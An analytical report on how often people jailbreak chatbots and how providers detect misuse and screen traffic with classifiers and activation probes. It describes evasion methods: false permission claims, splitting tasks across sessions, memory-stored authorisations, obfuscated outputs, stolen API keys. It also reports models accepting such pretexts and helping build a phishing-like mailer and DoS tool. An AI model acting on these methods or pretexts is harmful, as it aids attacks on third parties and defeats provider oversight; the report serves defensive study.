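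WildChat is a narrow basis for judging a trend. It covers April 2023 to April 2024, according to Ai2, the research institute that hosts it. The chat service behind it attracted mainly developers and others in the IT sector. People could use the service without an account, and Ai2 warns that this anonymity may have affected how toxic the conversations were. But people planning a serious crime had good reason to avoid a service that published its logs.

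*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a longer version of WildChat with chats from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but 3.5% of Copilot's. This difference matters here because fiction is a common source of explicit text and a common disguise for jailbreaks.

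All these records also predate agents that read email and browse the web on their own, so they contain what users typed but nothing that an outsider planted in a web page. A limit on human ingenuity also matters less once attackers can have an AI model write and refine their prompts, as OpenAI's testers already do.

Despite these objections, the evidence still supports a narrower claim, that most people who tested chatbots in 2023 and early 2024 used simple methods. The pattern was similar in a red-teaming contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), where 51% of the attack dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario, the idea behind DAN. The contest favoured familiar tricks, though, because participants had little time and could not use automated methods. Typical attempts are also a poor guide to rare, skilled attacks, a few of which could do more harm than thousands of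 simple ones.

### Five measurements, from 0.3% to 28%

Piet and colleagues' 54 jailbreaks make up about 0.3% of the WildChat prompts they checked, compared with 5.0% for Creo and colleagues' pool. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Creo and colleagues included rude users who weren't trying to get past anything, and their pool contains hacking contests and a site whose users shared their "wildest" chats. Piet and colleagues left out any attempt that didn't produce a toxic reply, whether because the exploit failed against Mistral, the payload was mild or the filter missed it. They also checked only single prompts, so they would tend to miss attacks that build up over a conversation.

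A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, last updated in September 2026, gives a figure in between. It contains 244,484 conversations that people had made public from ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and six other chatbots. One AI model screened the conversations, and a stronger one scored and categorised those that might be harmful. They labelled 1,173 (0.5%) as jailbreaks. No human checked these labels. The sample also isn't typical of ordinary use, because people share chats that are funny, impressive or outrageous. Results also depend on the classifier. Two classifiers, each run on about two million individual messages from the collection, flagged 1.7% and 4.8% as toxic or unsafe.

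Surveys give a far higher number because they count people. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*). Among those who answered the relevant question, 13.7% had tried once to get something the chatbot had refused, and 14.0% had tried several times. They gave three motives about equally often: entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and wanting a particular piece of information. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Both count as jailbreakers under the survey's broad definition, although a provider might have been willing to help them.

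| Source | What it counts | Rule for a jailbreak | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | WildChat prompts, 2023 | Toxic reply, then a human check | 0.3% |
| *sharetrawl* | Publicly shared chats, to September 2026 | AI model's judgement | 0.5% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations in six datasets | User's toxicity above 0.5 | 5.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | Prompts posted online, 2022–23 | Mostly users' own tags | 9.3% |
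| Grosse and Ebert | Weekly users in the UK, 2024 | Tried to get a refused answer | 28% |

The survey result is compatible with jailbreak attempts making up a very small share of messages. Suppose everyone sends 1,000 messages a year, and 28% of people make three attempts each. Attempts are then 0.08% of all messages, well below any other rate in the table.

None of these rates covers all chatbot traffic in 2026. The samples come from people who chose to publish their chats, post prompts or answer a survey, and most of them used models that providers have since replaced. The rates don't form a trend either, because the 9.3% in 2023 is a share of prompts from forums where people trade exploits, while the 0.5% in 2026 is a share of chats on a wide range of topics.

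### Newer records

The full version of WildChat-4.8M, WildChat's successor, could extend Creo and colleagues' trend to July 2025, but the public version leaves out the most relevant conversations. It contains 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). A researcher who applied the same toxicity rule to the public version would find a sharp drop in toxicity due entirely to the filtering.

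The removed third also doesn't show that abuse had grown. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later data, caused by prompts that followed identical templates for tasks such as translation, which look more like automated use than conversation. They excluded everything from September 2024 on to avoid most of these prompts. One person running a script can add more prompts to data like these than thousands of ordinary users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*, a filter for repeated phrasing cut about a million English conversations to 248,000.

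In collections that cover several chatbots, the overall toxicity rate also depends on each chatbot's share of the conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that *sharetrawl* later extended, has toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of its conversations, depending on the detector. The rate is about 3% to 4% on Perplexity, an AI search service, and 11% to 13% on Grok, xAI's chatbot. If Grok makes up a larger share of a later collection, the collection's overall rate will rise even if users on each platform behave the same. *sharetrawl* has 16,604 conversations from 2023 and 104,778 from 2026, but that increase partly reflects which links its maintainers could find.

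Honeypots, decoy systems that record whoever attacks them, avoid the problem of self-selected chats. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, set up four servers that imitated Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Over 84 days from late June 2026, the servers recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated scanners looking for exposed servers and listing the models on them. The team also saw prompt injections and attempts to extract information or run cryptocurrency-mining software.

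The number of interactions is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because the typical address sent two or three requests while one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. The decoys had no model behind them, so the team couldn't measure whether a jailbreak would have worked. The results show that people are looking for unprotected models in 2026, but an exposed private server attracts different visitors from ChatGPT. One 84-day period also can't show whether the activity is growing.

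### More attempts, or a larger share?

The number of attempts has almost certainly grown, although no public record measures it directly. Grosse and Ebert note that ChatGPT had just over 100 million users two months after its launch. That is about a twelfth of its weekly audience in December 2026. If each user sends as many messages as before, the number of attempts has grown unless their share of all messages fell by about 92%. None of the records shows a fall that large, though none covers the whole period with one method.

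The share of jailbreak attempts could have risen or fallen. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months, but the habits of users as a group did change, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. If jailbreaking works the same way, the share could fall as casual users join, even if the people already testing the limits carry on as before. Grosse and Ebert's results offer limited support, since people who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were more likely to have tried jailbreaking. But very new users also tried it more often than those in between, and none of these traits predicted jailbreaking in their regression model.

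A provider could measure the share of conversations that contain jailbreak attempts far better than outside researchers can, by drawing a random sample every month and applying the same definition each time. It would also have to keep the same classifier or rerun any new one on the older conversations. Otherwise, a classifier that caught twice as many attempts would double the reported number even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

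## What do records of real attackers show?

Files recovered from attackers' computers and cases that providers publish after an investigation give better evidence about serious attackers than public chat records do. The recovered files can show what one person typed into several companies' tools and what that person did when a tool refused. A provider sees mainly its own service, but it can link many accounts and knows which safeguards worked.

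### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, described logs it had collected from attackers' machines. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save the user's prompts on the computer where the tools run. The attackers had exposed these files online through mistakes in their own security, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

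Talos calls its collection "a significant corpus" but gives no total for logs, attackers or prompts. It counts sessions in only a few cases, and those counts are hard to compare. One operator had 64 sessions, in which the AI ran more than 500 commands. Another had two very long sessions, in which the AI took more than 4,200 actions.

The attackers wanted help writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, or finding security flaws. Some of those looking for flaws meant to report them for a reward, known as a bug bounty.

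Talos found that attackers often just claimed to own the system they were attacking, or described the work as a bug bounty or hacking contest. Others divided a project across sessions and files so that no single request revealed its purpose. A few wrote a general claim of permission into the tool's memory, where it applied to every later session. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

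One operator was building a system that sent real emails to old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator claimed that the addresses came from a social network he had once run, the model accepted this without evidence and dropped its objection. It also suggested an innocent explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies.

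In another case, a person with little programming knowledge asked the model for a tool to test a home network against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The model built it, and began to resist only when later messages suggested the tool was controlling other people's devices. By then the basic version was finished, and the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

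### Skilled attackers got more out of the same tools

Attackers' results depended heavily on what they already knew. The denial-of-service operator got a working tool but had to keep persuading the model to repair it. The email operator understood mail delivery but not software. His messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began to limit them.

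A more capable group built Hephaestus, a toolkit that can run a break-in from first scouting to lasting access without a human operator. It assigns narrow tasks, described in neutral language, to more than a dozen AI agents without giving any of them the overall aim. Talos found little or no sign of refusals. The group broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Attacks often failed even after a model agreed to help, and a jailbreak success rate would not capture those failures. The operator with 64 sessions had the AI try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without a successful login. A French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Its target list had 9,180 hosts, and the recovered output covered 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

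### What the logs can't settle

Some users in the logs may not have been attackers. One gave the model the rules of a real, private bug bounty programme, including which systems were off limits, and produced more than 40 findings. Talos judged this person to be a legitimate researcher. Honest security testers and criminals both say they have permission, and a model usually cannot check. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to support people who do this work for a living.

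Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection". That fairly describes how most of its cases ended, but the logs also contain a good number of refusals. In some of the doubtful bug bounty cases, models frequently demanded proof of permission. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, though in other conversations with the same operator, a short claim to own the site was enough. The safeguards were more inconsistent than absent, which is still a serious weakness against anyone willing to ask again.

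The sample is also skewed. It contains people who carelessly exposed their files and used tools that keep logs on the user's machine, so it misses careful attackers, who may use better methods. Talos then chose cases to show the range of what it had found. People who gave up after a refusal probably left fewer traces, so the logs may overstate how often attackers got what they asked for. Talos also doesn't name the model in most cases, so readers can't use its results to compare providers' safeguards.

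### Three of Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical of misuse.

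An Iranian who was building spyware and phishing pages used free Claude accounts across 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the person split the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with public and private partners.

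A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic discovered the work during internal investigations into suspected weapons development. The safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all, because its members hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the full plan. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Detecting such a divided project earlier would require systems that link separate sessions.

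In the third case, in May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform used an arrangement under which the content of requests was not stored, and its developers had added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

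Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. The classifier had blocked every exchange tied to the original request, but the research continued, partly with Claude's help editing documents that described the work in milder terms. A classifier can therefore block a request correctly and still only slightly delay the person who sent it.

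Outsiders supplied some of the leads. A tip from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on information that led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya.

The cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on those models to explain the absence of hacking cases. That is plausible, but attackers had less time to misuse Fable because it came out during the period. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it found.

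Two cases offer more direct support. In both, strong safeguards moved the misuse to another model instead of ending it. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because it considered their safeguards weaker. A researcher working on bird flu got help only from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that this greatly limited how much the researcher gained.

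### What other providers count

OpenAI's recent reports describe campaigns and clusters of accounts. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises the October edition, which covers two influence campaigns. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know who employed them. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research, so the campaign depended only partly on AI.

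OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many ordinary people hold that opinion, and a chatbot has no reason to refuse to express it. OpenAI banned the accounts for the covert campaign behind the comments. Work like this doesn't require a jailbreak, so the number of such campaigns is a measure of misuse but little evidence of how many people defeat a safeguard.

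Google draws on a wider range of evidence. It says its May 2026 edition used activity on Gemini, the company's own research, and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident response unit. The latest edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. An increase in Google's cases therefore wouldn't necessarily mean more misuse of Gemini.

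Microsoft's threat intelligence team described some of the same activity in a July 2026 report on an attack technique it called CaptiveCrunch. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group that used Claude stole data and delivered malware this way, through hotel Wi-Fi systems.

| Publisher | Main evidence | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Logs that attackers exposed | Cases, with sessions or actions for some |
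| Anthropic | Activity on Claude, outside tips | Operations, with accounts or exchanges for some |
| OpenAI | Activity on ChatGPT | Campaigns and clusters of banned accounts |
| Google | Gemini, investigated break-ins, own research | Attackers' uses of AI, on any company's model |

The same operation can appear in several of these reports under different names and be counted in different units, so adding up their cases would count some attackers twice. Each provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo says in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) that when attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them.

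### Stolen and resold access

Attackers also need an account, and many use somebody else's. An API key is a code that lets software use a provider's model, and the provider bills the key's owner. A session token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies one may not need the password. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found vendors who openly advertise stolen tokens.

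A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen Claude keys, according to Anthropic. The hacker searched publicly available software packages for keys that their owners had left exposed, then rotated between them so that the attack traffic mixed with the owners' normal use. The campaign had 42 targets, including European political parties and media, and the hacker broke into at least 14 of them. All the stolen keys in Anthropic's cases came from customers, not from Anthropic's systems.

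Stolen keys make account history less reliable for judging risk, because the attacker's requests seem to come from a customer with a good record. Cutting off a stolen key also cuts off its legitimate owner. Even without theft, the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people using them. Anthropic found one propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and one account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

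Buyers can be victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to a different model that it passed off as Claude. The group's software also stole customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Other services sell access to models that are already jailbroken. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (August 2026) examined Kriminal, a website that offers unrestricted AI for $12.99 to $99 a month. The code that the website sends to every visitor lists xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats, with models from Mistral and Meta for specialised tasks. Kriminal had told customers that it was not a jailbroken version of another company's model. It also offers Claude for long documents, but the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it.

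Kriminal adds the same instructions to every request, telling the model to ignore its limits. In the terms used earlier, these instructions are the exploit, and the customer supplies the payload. ThreatDown also got the chatbot to identify itself as Grok, but treats this as weaker evidence than the code because operators can make a chatbot give any answer. The research establishes which models Kriminal rents, but doesn't measure how often they comply with these requests.

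On its homepage, Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* cautions that nobody has verified these figures. Even if accurate, they average about eight messages per user, and one customer on the most expensive plan could send all 18,400 in a little over ten months. Kriminal looks like a small business that many people tried out of curiosity.

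ThreatDown argues that such services are hard to shut down because the hosting company, the payment processor and the AI providers each see only their own part. That applies less to xAI than to the others. If every request carries the same block of exploit text, xAI receives it thousands of times and could search for it. The operators could still reword the block or open another account, but each change would take some effort.

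Like Kriminal, Xanthorox is an underground product sold as an independent model. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models. Google says it disables accounts and projects that it links to malicious activity.

### From forum tutorial to product

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a seller called Trim on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. Maor works for Cato Networks, a security company. On March 13, 2026, Trim posted a free guide to six ways of getting Claude Opus to write malware. Some made the request look like routine professional work, and one repeated a refused request in a milder form. Trim claimed that the last method works 90% of the time, but nobody has tested this figure publicly. The guide also listed other models to try if Claude refused, and a source of black-market Claude keys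 for $4.

On June 21 Trim returned with an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites. It combines Claude Opus 4.8 and a Chinese model with 14 scanning tools. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help make money from it. Maor presents the three months between the tutorial and the scanner as a sign of how fast criminals turn a jailbreak into a business, but reports no sales or victims.

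Trim also said that the product used a modified version of a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5. Maor considers this a significant escalation, arguing that the prompt is the main source of Fable's rules about what it must never do. That argument probably overstates the prompt's value. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, and Fable also relies on separate classifiers that a copied prompt wouldn't disable. Because the scanner runs on Opus, the post isn't evidence that anyone had jailbroken Fable.

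### Why published cases give no rate

The number of published cases depends on how much misuse happens, how much of it the provider detects, and how much of that it publishes. As with counts of flagged messages, better detection can raise the number even if misuse stays the same. So can publishing a larger share of the detected cases.

Claims about trends have the same problem. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) relays Google's finding that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. That may well be right, and the cases are consistent with it, but recorded attacks could also rise because investigators are getting better at finding them and have more reason to look.

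Anthropic's report describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 separate biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is the closest thing to a systematic count in the report, and it is more informative than a selection of striking cases because the search covered a defined group and period. However, the report doesn't give the share of messages or users involved, or how many of the 35 efforts got past a safeguard.

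A refusal rate from one case doesn't generalise either. Claude refused nine out of ten of one Iranian's openly malicious requests, but the same person had more success with less obvious ones. The cases do provide detail about harm and about how safeguards fail, which the public chat records almost entirely lack.

### Are most attacks simple?

Individual prompts in the recovered logs mostly resemble those in the providers' cases. State-backed hackers who misused Gemini in 2025 posed as students in hacking contests, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, and Talos found the same sort of pretext. Attackers also commonly divide a task into smaller requests. Russian-speaking malware developers asked ChatGPT for code one step at a time after it had blocked direct requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied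 To China, Russia, North Korea*.

The operations around these prompts can be complex. Hephaestus had to divide the work carefully so that each request looked harmless. In a dating app scheme that Anthropic uncovered, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and wrote to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud wasn't visible in any single conversation. Measures of message complexity would show nothing unusual in either case.

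The attackers' records suggest that most people have no need to write much more complex attacks. Creo and colleagues offered a different explanation, that people may be unable to write them. In the records, a plain claim of ownership often worked, and when it didn't, switching models could be easier than writing a better prompt. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs spent a long time arguing with a model that refused to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram, then moved to an uncensored model, which did the work.

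Attackers with more resources search for technical methods when simple ones fail. One AI company that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning for distillation sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the few techniques that worked in a much larger campaign.

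## How does a provider screen messages as they arrive?

The attackers' records show that a model's own refusals can be unreliable, so providers also run safety classifiers on live traffic. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

### From written rules to training examples

A classifier needs many examples labelled harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic has language models write them. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

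A language model then writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic uses a model it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful examples. The company makes more examples by translating these, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply additional harmless messages so that the classifier learns what normal use looks like.

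Without the permitted list, the classifier blocks too many legitimate questions. Written rules make the system easy to extend. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. But generated examples may not resemble real messages, and a classifier can lose accuracy as attackers change their methods.

### Checking the prompt and the reply

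The 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models that Anthropic had retrained for the task. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block both forbidden requests and attempts to set up a code between user and chatbot, because a coded reply could get past the output classifier.

The output classifier had a harder job, because chatbots display their replies as they write them. If the system waited for a complete reply before checking it, users would face a long delay. The classifier therefore updated its score after every token. The score p_t is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as p_t exceeds a threshold, so a reply of T tokens gets through only if

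max(p_1, p_2, …, p_T) ≤ threshold.

One mistaken high score is enough to cut off a harmless reply, and a long reply has more chances to produce one. The researchers therefore changed the training target gradually. At first they penalised errors in each score p_t separately, which makes learning stable. Later they penalised errors in the highest score so far, which decides whether the reply continues.

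### The 2025 results

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten, even though an answer counted as a success if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

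A revised version was much more practical. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

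The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of prompts, and people who could keep trying had more success. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to break it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

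### Judging the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between input and output checks. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and has the model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply, for example by giving dangerous substances innocent names. A classifier that receives only the reply may be unable to decode it.

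These disguises also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack of this type and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get bad advice. But the gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

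Anthropic replaced the two checks with a single exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the prompt. To compare the designs, the researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one, a little under half the rate. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to check replies.

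### A probe for all traffic and a classifier for the suspicious part

Most messages are plainly harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more intensive classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because any exchange it escalates by mistake gets a second check before the system refuses anything.

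In the first version of this design, a small language model screened everything and escalated about 10% of traffic. The final version replaced that small model with an activation probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. The model has to compute them anyway in order to write its reply. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

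p_t = σ(w · a_t + b).

Here a_t contains the activations from all layers at token t, w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a probe on one of Google's open models needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A simple probe of this type makes too many mistakes, but two changes to its training helped. The first was to average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger it. The second was to give most weight to the tokens where the probe's score was highest, which helps with conversations that begin innocently and turn harmful later. The training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would raise the probe's score on the innocent opening too. With the new weighting, the probe can still score the opening as harmless.

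If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The two scores are combined, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and the result is converted to a probability. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The test was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored the traffic without controlling it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about 500 per million.

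| System | Compute (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 40-fold saving in compute compared with the single exchange classifier. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Some of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software. The paper reports that screening now takes about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

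The drop in refusals is smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports. Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% with the original system's 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure came from a different classifier and a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design on live traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries. Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, including any that should have been refused.

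### How hard is it to break?

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than earlier versions. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be 48%, and even at the oldest design's rate it would be about 12%. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests, so the counts aren't strictly comparable.

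A more serious caveat is that a bounty programme can miss weaknesses that a more skilled team could find. Participants found no jailbreak that made the two-stage system that had no probe answer every question as fully as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A software error can also make an accurate classifier ineffective. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the apparent success came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

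### Google and OpenAI

Google also uses probes in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to screen because they resemble legitimate security work. When choosing a threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad as a miss.

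Very long prompts caused the worst failures. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks buried in large amounts of code, because a few malicious lines hardly changed the average. The researchers' preferred design, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed 3% of those attacks. Sending only the probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

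Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its final output. In Google's tests, though, the preferred probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Flash did. It also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The two companies tested different models and kinds of misuse, so Google's figures don't show how often Anthropic's probe would fail.

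OpenAI has screened messages in two stages since at least 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first detects whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology. If it is, a more compute-intensive classifier judges whether the content is dangerous. A false claim of good intentions shouldn't get past the topic filter, since it doesn't change the topic. But the filter also has to send harmless messages about sensitive topics, such as biology homework, to the second stage.

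### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends on how rare hostile messages are, as well as on its error rates. If h is the share of messages that are hostile, d the share of those that the classifier detects, and f its false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h)).

Suppose a provider handles 100 million messages, detects 95% of hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. The hostile shares in the table are also assumptions.

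| Hostile share | Hostile messages | Caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 49,950 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,995 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 950 | about 50,000 | 2% |

The number of real attacks falls from the first row to the last, while the classifier is equally good throughout and the number of false alarms hardly changes. If a provider banned everyone with a flagged message, about a third of the flags behind those bans would be mistakes in the first row and 98% in the last.

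Anthropic's shadow deployment gives some idea of which row is closest for weapons requests. The first row implies that the classifier flags 0.145% of all messages, almost three times the 0.05% that Anthropic recorded. If Anthropic's system detects 95% of hostile queries, at most about 1 in 1,900 messages were hostile, even if every flag was correct. The paper doesn't report how many flags were correct, so the true share could be far lower.

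A first stage helps because a larger share of the messages that reach the second stage are hostile. In the last row, if a probe escalated 5.5% of messages and missed no attacks, one in 5,500 messages reaching the second classifier would be hostile, instead of one in 100,000. The second classifier would still have to be very accurate, or most of its alarms would be false.

### What a false alarm costs the user

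A provider that expects many false alarms has a reason to make each one less disruptive. Anthropic used fallback for this purpose when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and said at the time that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's classifiers cover much more, including hacking and most of biology and chemistry.

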